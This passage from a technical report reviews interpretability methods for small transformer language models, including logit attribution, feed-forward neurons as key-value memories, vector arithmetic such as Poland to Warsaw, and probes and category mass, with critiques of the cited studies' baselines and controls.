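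*READ* (2026) measured this problem in a video model, where 32% to 44% of the output direction responded only to the stream's length. The typical block in that model moved the stream by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%, so an approximation made at the final state is worst for the early blocks. These proportions may differ in language models. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every normalization layer from all four GPT-2 models, which raised GPT-2 XL's validation loss by only 0.03. Direct logit attribution avoids the problem in these modified models and gives the exact direct effect of each component.

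Even an exact direct effect leaves out what a component does through later blocks. In the animal example, the first head directly adds only 1 to "cat". But if the feed-forward module responds to the signal that this head brought from "vet", removing the head would also remove the module's 3. Attribution assigns those 3 to the module because it was the last to write them.

Later blocks can also cancel what an earlier component wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer GPT-2-style model of width 512. The output of one head in the first block stays in the residual stream through the second block. In the third block, six of the eight heads write roughly the negative of that output, which removes about 91% of it. To check that these heads were responding to the first-block head, the researchers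 hid its output from their values. With the output hidden, 91% of it remained after the third attention module, compared with 12% normally.

This cancellation makes the attribution misleading. GELU-4L continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and attribution shows the early head raising "bottom" above "top". But the attribution hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues gave the head input from unrelated texts, so the head can't have been using the cupboard sentence. The same replacement greatly changed the results for four other heads with high attributions, as expected if those heads respond to the text. They recommend also using activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another run and measures the change in the output, including changes that pass through later blocks.

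### Which texts activate a feed-forward neuron

Attribution can divide a feed-forward module further, because its output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

f_ℓ = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = φ(x · k_i)

Here x is the module's input, φ is the nonlinear function, and k_i and v_i are the key and value of neuron i. The formula leaves out biases.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined keys and values in a 16-layer, 247-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key, they ran every training sentence through the model, cut off after each word in turn, and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that most activated that key's neuron. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each as shallow, such as a repeated final word, or semantic,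 such as a shared topic.

The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Some 65% to 80% of the text beginnings fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 texts ended in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or the news media. A neuron in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows that had no final word in common.

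Geva and colleagues also ran a test without annotators that supported the annotators' findings. They removed one word from the texts that most activated each of 1,600 neurons. Removing the last word changed the neurons' activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, so the upper neurons depend less on the most recent word.

The study did not annotate random directions for comparison, and in the lowest layers these might have matched recognizable patterns almost as well. The state there still depends heavily on the current word, so the 25 texts that score highest along almost any direction will probably include several that end in the same word. This is less of a concern for the television neuron, because its texts share a topic but end in different words.

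The researchers multiplied each value vector by the output matrix and compared the top-scoring token with the word that followed the training text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, about 9,000 times the chance rate for a vocabulary of 267,744 words. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most, including one that ended "owing in large".

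However, single neurons rarely determine the module's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the module's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. When the module changed the stream's top token, the new one was usually a token that neither the stream nor the module had ranked first.

### Value vectors multiply token probabilities

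Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what adding one weighted value vector does to a readout. Leaving out normalization, the new probability of token w is

p(w) ∝ exp(u_w · x) × exp(u_w · m_i v_i)

The second factor multiplies the token's previous value, and dividing by the new total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product u_w · v_i is a fixed score for each token, while the activation m_i depends on the text. If a neuron's fixed scores are 1.5 for "coffee", 1.4 for "tea" and 0 for "rope", an activation of 2 multiplies the three tokens' values by about 20, 16 and 1 before the rescaling. An activation of 0.5 multiplies them by about 2.1, 2.0 and 1. The order of the multipliers is the same for any positive activation, but GPT-2's nonlinear function can also give slightly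 negative activations, which reverse it.

Because the scores are fixed, a neuron can be described without running any text. In GPT-2, one value vector gives its highest scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". To see how common such vectors are, Geva and colleagues took ten value vectors from each layer of GPT-2 small and of the 16-layer model from the 2020 study. Annotators looked at each vector's top 30 tokens, marked patterns that covered at least four of them, and labelled the patterns semantic, syntactic or (in the 16-layer model) names. As a baseline, they did the same with ten random vectors that matched the mean and spread of the real ones.

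| Share of top-30 tokens that fit a pattern | GPT-2 small | 16-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Lowest and highest layers | about 20% to 65% | about 40% to 70% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole feed-forward outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole outputs, not counting common words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The 37% figure means that about 11 of a vector's 30 top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with about 5 (16%) for a random vector. The difference is proportionally larger for semantic patterns alone, at 24.9% against 4% in GPT-2 small. The 16% is a rough estimate, because it comes from only ten random vectors with about half a pattern each, or about five patterns in total.

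Whole feed-forward outputs were harder to interpret than single value vectors because they mostly raised the scores of common words and punctuation. This may really be their main effect, or the sum of hundreds of vectors may have a meaning that later blocks can use but a list of 30 tokens doesn't show.

The 2020 study had suggested that feed-forward modules might work by vetoing the leading token. The 2022 study tested this in GPT-2 medium by scoring tokens with the ten value vectors that contributed most at each layer. Tokens that had just reached first place for good received an average score of 1.3 and a highest score of 8.5, compared with 0.1 and 4.0 for tokens that had just lost first place. Geva and colleagues concluded that a leading token usually falls because the module pushes other tokens above it. The last two layers were an exception, with some strong negative scores for the leading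 token. But ten neurons typically account for only about 5% of a module's total weight, so this test would miss a weak veto spread over thousands of other neurons.

They also tested whether the decoded meanings affect generated text. They chose ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and set the activation of each to 3. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. So adding these vectors pushes the text in the direction their top tokens suggest. This doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses them to avoid toxic text, because their activations aren't ordinarily fixed at 3 for every token. Switching off toxic vectors had no significant effect in Belrose and colleagues' test on GPT-2 medium.

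### How attention brings the context

Feed-forward modules get information from earlier positions only through attention. Direct logit attribution can show which positions a head's contribution came from, because the head's output is a weighted sum over those positions. *Summing Up the Facts* uses this to divide each head's effect on a logit among the source tokens. For example, if a head adds 1.2 to the logit for "food" after "The cat ate the", 1.0 might come from "ate" and 0.2 from "cat".

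Heads can also affect the prediction in different ways. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained a model with one layer, two heads and no feed-forward module. Given two names and a repeat of one of them, the model had to predict the other. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other lowered the score of the wrong one. With invented numbers, if one head adds 2 to both names and the other adds 1 to the right name and −2 to the wrong one, the totals are 3 and 0. Neither head's contribution alone explains the result, since the head that adds the most raises both names equally.

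### From Poland to Warsaw

The most detailed small-model example of a prediction changing from one word to a related one involves both kinds of update. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 medium a prompt with one solved question (the capital of Somalia is Mogadishu) followed by the same question about Poland. They read the top token at the last position after each of the 24 blocks.

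The first twelve layers decoded to nonsense. "Poland" was the top token from layer 16 to layer 19, and "Warsaw" from layer 20 to the end. The feed-forward module in block 20 caused the change from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Poland" was no longer the top token at any stage, and "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 17. Merullo and colleagues suggest that attention copies "Warsaw" directly when it is in the text, and otherwise copies "Poland" for the feed-forward modules to transform. They did not trace the attention heads that would do this copying.

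To test the feed-forward step, researchers saved the vector that the feed-forward module in block 20 had added. They then ran the model on a text that doesn't mention capitals, in which the nonsense phrase "table mug free China" repeats until the model predicts "China" next. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in blocks 19 to 24 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top token.

It may seem odd that one fixed vector can produce both "Warsaw" and "Beijing". It can do so if it raises capitals in general and lowers countries, while the stream already favours the capital of the right country. With invented logits:

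| | "China" | "Beijing" | "Poland" | "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that favours "China" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Saved vector adds | −2 | +4 | −2 | +4 |
| Result | 4 | 7 | −1 | 4 |

When the starting state favours "Poland", with logits of 1, 0, 6 and 3, adding the same vector gives −1, 4, 4 and 7, and "Warsaw" wins. As in the animal example, the update selects a category and the stream determines which member of it is predicted. Apart from the effects of normalization and later attention modules, which can still be affected by the change, a fixed vector adds the same amount to the "Beijing" logit whatever the stream contains. The link between China and Beijing must therefore come mainly from the stream and the geometry of the token vectors rather than from the saved update.

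The results over the full set of countries fit this account. Before the edit, the correct capital ranked about 10th on average, even though the text contained no request for a capital. The edit raised it to about 3rd and made it the top token in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the edit had no real effect, typically leaving the country's name as the top token. Sometimes the top token was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Such errors would be expected if the vector raises the scores of many capitals and the stream's link to the right one is weak. Measuring how much the vector raises the scores of other countries' capitals would test this explanation directly.

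The method worked better for capitalizing a word's first letter, where the right form ranked first in 53.5% of cases, and worse for past tenses, at 7.8%. Changing one block's feed-forward output moved the right answer up the ranking but not to first place, so the model probably makes the change over several blocks. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the capitalization vector again worked well, but the other two vectors had weaker effects.

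The mechanism also seems to require relations in which each word has a single partner. In three tasks without this property, such as naming the language of a country, the first word did not become the top prediction before the answer did. One of these tasks asked for an animal's category, and "anaconda" could be matched with "snake" or "reptile". GPT-2 medium got only about 30% of those questions right. The country-to-capital result therefore doesn't show that the model finds an animal's category by adding a similar vector.

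Merullo and colleagues compare their mechanism to word2vec, an older method of learning word vectors in which the difference between "man" and "woman" roughly matches the difference between "king" and "queen". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that such arithmetic works well in language models only within the part of the state that represents meaning. The rest of the state for "boat" may represent that the word starts with "b" or rhymes with "coat", and adding or subtracting whole states mixes this information with the word's meaning.

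### Whether value vectors represent concepts

An annotator who labels a value vector "food and drink" after reading its top tokens can easily be wrong. With 30 tokens and no category fixed in advance, an annotator can often find four that have something in common, as happened with the random vectors. A stricter test is to use the label to predict something new.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large set. In one test, a language model describes what activates a neuron or feature, then predicts from that description alone whether it will activate on other texts. Neurons and sparse autoencoders scored similarly on all eight measures in the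 study, so the original neurons seem to be about as easy to describe as features trained for the purpose.

Another of the measures weakens this support. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from a few neurons or features. These are their results for the middle layers of two models that are larger than the small models considered here:

| Classifier accuracy | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
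|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Same architecture with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

An untrained model scores within 0.03 to 0.04 of the trained neurons. Random weights still preserve information about which words are in the text, and the words alone often reveal its sentiment. A neuron that correlates with a concept is therefore weak evidence that training put the concept there.

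Many neurons also have more than one meaning. In the 16-layer model, annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per key and 1.5 concepts per value vector. These averages come from separate annotation tasks, but they suggest that several kinds of text can trigger the same update. A neuron that raises drink words adds the same vector whether it was activated by a text about cafés or by an unrelated phrase, and other neurons then have to cancel that update where drink words don't fit. The value vector shows how a neuron changes the readout, but not which texts activate it.

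The concept account is weakest in early layers. The top tokens of value vectors in these layers almost never matched the words that followed the texts activating their neurons, although annotators still found patterns among those tokens. Geva and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the earlier layers may not use the output matrix's coordinates. The tuned lens paper's test on Pythia-160M also gave the account little support, since feed-forward output vectors scored barely higher than shuffled ones. But the test used automatic scores instead of annotators and covered an untied model, so it doesn't directly contradict the GPT-2 result.

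GPT-2 uses the same token embeddings for input and output, so a value vector close to the embeddings of "coffee" and "tea" is ambiguous in a way that better annotation can't resolve. Adding the vector in a late block probably makes a drink more likely as the next word, but in an early block it could instead mark the current word as a drink for later blocks to use.

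## When semantic categories become readable

Researchers can measure when a category such as "animals" becomes readable by adding up the probability that a readout gives to the category's members, training a probe to recognize the category, or comparing distances between words inside and outside it. Any measurement needs a baseline, because a readout or classifier returns some result for "animals" even when the state contains no information about animals.

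### Category mass

Category mass suits the next word, because a readout already gives a probability for every next token. For a category C at layer ℓ, it is

M_ℓ(C) = Σ_{v∈C} q_ℓ(v)

The probabilities in the earlier five-token example, for the text "The vet fed the", regroup as follows.

| Layer | "cat" | "dog" | Animals | Foods | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 64.9% |
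| 6 | 37.9% | 37.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| 12 | 93.5% | 4.7% | 98.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The probability of "cat" is the total probability of the animal words times the share of that total that goes to "cat". This is 0.758 × 0.5 at layer 6 and 0.981 × 0.953 at layer 12. The category can settle before the word does. All of the rise in "cat" between layers 2 and 6 comes from the increase in the animal total, and most of the later rise comes from "cat" gaining share over the other animal.

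Entropy splits in the same way, into uncertainty about the category and uncertainty about the word within it. If "the" counts as its own category, uncertainty about the category falls from 0.89 to 0.72 nats between layers 2 and 6, while uncertainty about the word within it rises from 0.24 to 0.60. Total entropy rises because the second change is larger.

The 17.6% for animals at layer 2 is not evidence of an animal category, because foods have exactly the same mass. It is also below the 40% that animals would get from an even spread, since they are two of the five tokens.

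With a real vocabulary, the size of the word list matters more. If a readout spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, a list of 200 animals would get 0.40% and a list of 20 foods 0.04%. Word frequency also affects how much probability a list gets. A researcher can correct for this by dividing each list's probability by its average over unrelated texts. Suppose foods average 0.5% and animals 0.2%. In a text where both reach 0.6%, foods are at 1.2 times their usual level and animals at 3 times theirs.

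Words that span several tokens need a different correction. If a tokenizer splits "anaconda" into "an" and "aconda", counting "an" as an animal adds the probability of every phrase that begins with "an" to the animal category. The word's probability is the probability of "an" times the probability of "aconda" after it, which takes a second run of the model with "an" appended. Keeping only one-token words is simpler, but it removes rarer words and may shrink one category more than another. Words such as "chicken", which is both an animal and a food, are best left out.

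A single word can also account for nearly all of a category's mass, as "cat" does at layer 12. Removing "cat" and rescaling the rest helps check whether the readout favours other animals too. "Dog" then has 71%, and the two foods together have 19%. Conversely, if 200 animals have 0.1% each, the category has 20%, but the top ten tokens may include no animals.

### Probes and their controls

A linear probe for animals has one weight per coordinate of the residual stream and a constant c:

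p(animal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h_ℓ + c)))

In GPT-2 small, w has 768 weights. Such a probe can fit any labels on up to 769 words, unless the words' vectors are affinely dependent. For example, it can correctly classify all 300 words in a training set even if their labels are random. Only its accuracy on held-out words is informative, and all sentences that contain a given word have to go in the same set, training or test. Otherwise, the probe can learn from a training sentence that "cat" is an animal and apply that label in a test sentence, without learning anything that applies to other animals.

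Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe shows how well it can do by guessing. This level can be far from 50%, since if only a tenth of the objects in a dataset are edible, a probe that always answers "not edible" is right 90% of the time. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) separated content words from function words with 88% accuracy, using only measurements of how each word's surroundings change across layers. With shuffled labels, accuracy was still 59%.

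When a probe predicts the category of the current word, layer 0 already contains the token's embedding, so only an improvement over layer 0 can come from the blocks. But when a probe predicts the category of the next word, layer 0 should give no signal if all the prompts end in the same token at the same position. If the probe beats chance at layer 0 in this case, the data have a flaw, such as animal prompts that are longer than food prompts.

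### Distances within and between categories

Distance-based measures need no training. A common one divides the average distance between words from different categories by the average distance between words from the same category. A ratio above 1 means the categories form clusters, at least loosely.

A few very large coordinates can hide these clusters. In the earlier example, one of GPT-2 small's coordinates is 300 and the other 767 have a typical size of 1. If, without the large coordinate, two foods have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and a food and an animal have a similarity of 0, including it raises these values to 0.996 and 0.992, so all the words look almost identical. Removing the large coordinate restores the difference. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation also reduces the problem, but it gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary and may contain only noise.

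The way activations are scaled before probing can change a study's conclusions about depth. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on 215 prompts from 16 kinds of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning. The four instruction-tuned models, which included Mistral-7B, were much larger than the small models this report covers. The main analysis standardized each coordinate, and its rankings correlated at only 0.287 with those from raw activations and 0.101 with those from vectors rescaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes decodable in the early, middle or late layers.

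### The category of the current word

The lookup table already contains a good deal of category information, as the car brands near "Nissan" in GPT-2 medium showed. *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (2021) trained a linear classifier on 535 labelled words and used it to sort about 2,800 words from Wikipedia into 47 semantic categories. The classifier's input was one fixed vector per word, with no context. These vectors came from the spaCy software library, so this is only indirect evidence about GPT-2's own embeddings.

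Sparse autoencoders give a closer view of GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the standard public set, which has 24,576 features at each of twelve points in the residual stream. Each autoencoder takes its input from the stream just before a block, as *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) specifies for layer 6, so "layer 0" in this set is the embedding.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched this set for features that respond to a single word and its variants. They found 364, of which 91% were at layer 0. Some concentration there is unavoidable, because an embedding contains only a token and its position. More surprisingly, only about 330 of the 24,576 features at layer 0 qualified. This is partly because the definition is strict, since dropping the whole-word requirement raises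 the total across layers from 364 to 4,227. Other features at layer 0 probably respond to groups of tokens. Some of these groups could be categories such as foods, but the study doesn't sort them by meaning.

The features change abruptly after the first block. About 87% of those at layer 0 have no close match at layer 1, compared with 16% between layers 1 and 2. This fits the idea that the first block rewrites the token's vector, but it doesn't show that category information appears or disappears there, because new directions can carry the same information. The number of single-word features also depends on the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues found that these features were 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, two larger models with differently trained autoencoders.

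The features that attention adds in GPT-2 small become more abstract with depth until the late blocks. According to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), features in the first four blocks respond mainly to single tokens and pairs of tokens. Features for families of related verbs appear from the fifth block, and features for phrases about reasoning, time and distance appear in the eighth and ninth. The late blocks return to more syntactic features. Researchers based these descriptions on inspecting the leading features of each head, without a baseline. The descriptions suggest that deeper layers mostly add context to a word whose usual category is available from the start.

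#### Probing 20 features of everyday objects

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, measured word meaning in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers and is about twice the size of the largest models counted as small here. Bogdan gave the model two-word texts such as "An apple", covering 300 objects, and trained a classifier at each layer for each of 20 common features. The labels came from people who had listed features of the objects, for example that an apple is edible. Each object appeared in only one text, so the cross-validation always tested the classifiers on new words.

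Average accuracy in the residual stream peaked in layers 2 to 7, then fell before rising again in the final layers. The early rise can occur even if the embedding already contains the category, because many of the objects take several tokens and Bogdan averaged the states of a word's tokens. At layer 0, the average of two meaningless pieces reveals little about the object because the early blocks haven't yet combined them.

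Busigin and Pinter provide some support for this explanation. In an early layer, their probe could already predict whether the model would reconstruct a split word well or badly, even for words outside the training set. Bogdan also suggests that the embeddings may be organized more for syntax than for meaning. Repeating the experiment with one-token objects would help decide between the two explanations. If the early rise disappeared, joining would explain it.

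Relations between two objects were most readable later, in layers 8 to 12. One of Bogdan's tests used texts such as "A leaf and a deer" and asked whether the animal would eat the food. Bogdan trained the classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. A classifier that had only learned to associate leaves with "yes" would fail, because the right answer for each food flips between the two groups. Accuracy on this test peaked at layer 10.

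The layer at which a category becomes readable also depends on the position being read. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and read the last word, the features of the object at the beginning were still decodable above chance, but in deeper layers. Decoding of the same label can therefore peak in an early layer at the object's own position and in a late layer elsewhere in the text.

The fall after layer 7 may have little to do with categories as such. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the current token best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovers and drops again near the end. A word's identity determines its usual category, so anything that makes "apple" harder to recognize will probably do the same for "edible". Training a token probe and a category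 probe on the same states would show whether the category fades faster than the word.

City names may be more stable across layers than other words. Vallisa and colleagues compared each token's nearest neighbours at different layers in four models and found that proper nouns kept theirs comparatively well. The neighbours of determiners, pronouns and prepositions changed considerably by the middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, which predict the next token as GPT-2 does, but changed little in the other two models, which read text in both directions. The researchers describe the last layer of Gemma and Llama as representing the coming token rather than the current one. If so, a probe for the current word should lose accuracy near the output even if earlier layers preserve the word's category.

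#### Where GPT-2 XL uses an animal's category

Causal tracing gives some evidence about where a model uses a category. Researchers disturb the subject's embeddings, restore some of the model's original internal outputs, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. *Beyond Individual Facts* (2024) applied this method to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, for groups ranging from the American crow and the dog to all chordates.

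The effect of the feed-forward modules peaked around layer 5 or layer 15 at the subject's last token, while the effect of attention peaked between layers 27 and 31 at the prompt's last token. This suggests that the model processes the animal in the first third of its layers and moves the result to the answer position after the midpoint. The feed-forward peak was at layer 16 for the dog, layer 5 for its genus and layer 15 for mammals, so it did not move consistently deeper as the categories became broader.

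### Opposite profiles in two models of the same size

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) compared two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used 20 idiomatic sentences, such as "bite the bullet", and 20 conventional ones, such as "the dog is outside". These labels describe how a sentence uses language, not semantic categories like animals or foods. For each layer, the researchers averaged the states over each sentence and trained a logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart.

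| Model | Best accuracy | Best layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.5% | 12 to 16 | stays high |
| Gemma-3-1B | 85% | 0 | falls to near chance |

Permutation tests with shuffled labels confirmed that the best layers beat chance. But with 40 sentences, an accuracy of 85% (34 correct) has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The layer 0 result also raises a doubt about the labels. Tokens have received no context at that layer, so the average of the embeddings depends only on which words the sentence contains. Gemma's 85% therefore can't come from recognizing an idiom as a phrase. It probably comes from differences in vocabulary, which could also help a probe on Llama. A fairer test would use the same phrase both literally and as an idiom.

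The choice of coordinates may explain part of the contrast between the models. Bollepally and colleagues kept only the 15 coordinates per layer that contributed most to the variation across sentences, out of 1,152 in Gemma and 2,048 in Llama. This is close to the opposite of removing outliers. If a few coordinates in Gemma's deep layers vary greatly for reasons unrelated to idioms, the selection will keep them and may discard the ones that distinguish the sentences. The decline in Gemma could then be limited to these 15 coordinates.

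In Gemma, the average idiomatic state and the average conventional state moved further apart up to layer 25, while the probe's accuracy went down. This can happen if the spread within each group grows faster than the distance between the averages. For example, two groups whose averages are 2 units apart, each with a spread of 1, are easier to separate than two groups whose averages are 10 units apart, each with a spread of 20. The distance between averages is therefore difficult to interpret without the spread within each group.

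Models in the GPT-2 family differ in a similar way on another kind of label. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), classifiers had to identify whether a text was a sentiment, arithmetic or question-answering task. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy climbed sharply after the midpoint and levelled off in the final layers. In DistilGPT-2, which has fewer layers, it peaked in the middle. Because these labels describe whole prompts, the results don't show when a food word becomes recognizable as a food.

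### Contrastive projection and the next word

For the next word, plain readouts have the problem that common tokens fill the top ranks. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, reduces this problem by subtracting the states of two closely matched prompts, A and B, before decoding:

Δz_ℓ = W_U (h_ℓ(A) − h_ℓ(B))

According to the readout, tokens with high positive values are more likely after A than after B, and the reverse is true for tokens with strongly negative values. Whatever the two states share cancels out. The method skips the final normalization, but Tuomi notes that the normalization's learned shift would also cancel in the difference. This cancellation would be useful in GPT-2 small, where the shift gives common words a large advantage.

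#### Capital and currency

Tuomi applied the method to "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is" in Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. At "Japan", the model predicts "is" as the next token for both prompts, so that prediction cancels in the difference. In the late layers, the difference gives words such as "city" and "Location" for the capital prompt, and "currencies" and "denomination" for the currency prompt. One token later, at "is", it gives "Tokyo", "London", "Paris" and "Beijing" for the capital prompt, and "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" for the currency prompt.

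The relation is thus readable at "Japan", and its possible answers at "is". A plain readout at "Japan" shows mainly "is", because the model has to predict that word next. Information that the model keeps for later positions can be present without affecting the readout's top-ranked words.

Both prompts mention Japan, so the subtraction removes much of what is specific to Japan and leaves what capitals have in common. London could therefore rank highly in the difference even if Phi-2 already represented Tokyo as the answer. Contrastive projection is good at isolating a category but poor at showing whether the model has selected a member of it, so the list of capitals does not establish that Phi-2 narrows the answer to capital cities before selecting one.

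#### Hot dogs and cold dogs

A second comparison extends to small models. Tuomi compared "The hot dog was", which leads to foods, with "The cold dog was", which leads to animals, in Phi-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The word "dog" is the same in both prompts, so any difference at its position comes from context. To strengthen the signal there, Tuomi also averaged the differences between "hot dog" and each of "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog".

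| | Phi-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food readable at "was" from layer | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Best food rank at "dog", one pair (0 is top) | 0 | 17 | 60 |
| Best food rank at "dog", five pairs | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Probe's probability of food, "hot dog" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last row comes from a linear probe that Tuomi trained on clear cases, such as "steak" and "kitten", and applied to "dog". It classified "hot dog" as a food in all three models and "cold dog" as an animal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, no food word ranked near the top of the readout at that position, so the lack of such words in a readout doesn't show that the category is absent. However, the probe may have responded partly to "hot", because hot things in text are often meals. Testing it on "hot stove" and "cold pizza" would check this.

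Swapping states between the prompts showed where Phi-2 uses the difference. Food words had a probability of 0.16 as the next token in the hot-dog prompt. Replacing the state at "dog" with the one from the cold-dog prompt reduced this to 0.00 at layer 2, but only to 0.13 at layer 20. The same replacement at "was" had no effect at layer 2 and reduced the probability to 0.00 at layer 20. The food information therefore moves from "dog" to "was" between these layers. Tuomi did not repeat the swaps in the two smaller models.

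#### What the food share can hide

Tuomi also moved the cold-dog state towards the hot-dog state along chosen directions, and measured foods' share of the total probability for foods and animals. At layer 20, moving along a direction for edibility gave a food share of 0.03, and moving along a direction away from pets gave 0.01. Moving along both gave 0.98, so Tuomi concludes that the model needs high edibility and low "petness" at once.

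These results can be explained without any special interaction between the edits, because a share near 0 barely moves even when the underlying ratio changes a lot. The natural logarithm of the food-to-animal ratio is −3.5 after the first edit, −4.6 after the second and 3.9 after both. These values fit simple addition if the log ratio starts at about −12 and the edits add 8.5 and 7.4. A starting ratio of roughly 1 to 160,000 would round to the 0.00 that Tuomi reports. Studies of category mass should therefore report log ratios as well as percentages.

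A high share can also overstate how strongly the model predicts a category. In the unedited hot-dog prompt, foods have almost all of the combined probability for foods and animals, but their total probability is only 0.16. Words such as "too" and "more" account for much of the rest.

#### Different words in different networks

The top-ranked words in a contrastive readout depend on the network. Tuomi compared five Pythia-410M models that differ only in their random starting weights, using contrasts such as Paris and French against Tokyo and Japanese. The top-ten lists of two models overlapped by 0.08 on average, where 1 means identical lists. But a set of words chosen to represent each side moved in the expected direction in all 20 combinations of model and contrast. A fixed word list is therefore a safer measure than the top-ranked words, provided the researcher chooses it before looking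 at the readout.

Narrow models also make chance matches more likely. Tuomi gives a threshold for how much of a vector's squared length must lie along a token's direction before the token stands out from random alignments:

f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

Here V is the vocabulary size and d is the width. The threshold for Phi-2 is 0.89%. "Fried", the top food word at "dog" in Phi-2, reached 0.6%, which is below the threshold, and it ranked first partly because the readout gives higher scores to tokens with long unembedding vectors. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, so its threshold is 2.9%, and a similar signal there would be even harder to tell from chance.

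### The missing measurement in small models

No published study seems to track category mass across the layers of GPT-2 small, or a model of similar size, with controls for category size, frequency and multi-token words. The nearest result in GPT-2 small comes from sparse autoencoders. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) summarizes work by Bloom and Lin on layer 8, where some autoencoder features raise the scores of small sets of tokens. This shows that a preference for groups of next words is readable two thirds of the way through the model, but it doesn't show at which layer that preference first appears.

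The closest study in larger models is *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026). They asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to list animals, and the models listed several from one group, such as sea animals, before moving to another, such as pets. Using the J-lens on four of the models, they counted how many of the top 25 tokens were animals from the current group that had not yet been listed. As this number fell, the model became more likely to switch groups.

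The model might switch groups simply because it runs out of sea animals. Leckie and colleagues checked this by counting all the animals left in the group, but the J-lens count predicted switches better than this count did in every model except Qwen2.5-7B. Labels such as "water" also became stronger before the model switched to the matching group. The effects were generally clearest in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a direction built from a target group's members made the model switch to that group in up to 68% of trials, and adding the label's direction did so in up to 45%. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, is still larger than the models in the small range. Counting top tokens is also a cruder measure than summing probabilities.

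Without such measurements, accounts of narrowing rely on examples. *HyperLens* (2026) describes models as moving from abstract intents to concrete entities, and cites what it calls qualitative evidence: words such as "I", "want" and "know" in layers 12 to 18 of Qwen2.5-7B. These examples can't show whether the words are more common in those readouts than in readouts of unrelated prompts.

A controlled experiment would be feasible in GPT-2 small. It would start with equally long lists of one-token animals and foods, matched for frequency, and with prompts of equal length that all end in "the". The prompts should separate the topic of the context from the category of the next word:

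| | Next word: animal | Next word: food |
|---|---|---|
| Context mentions an animal | "The dog chased the" | "The dog ate the" |
| Context mentions a food worker | "The baker fed the" | "The baker burned the" |

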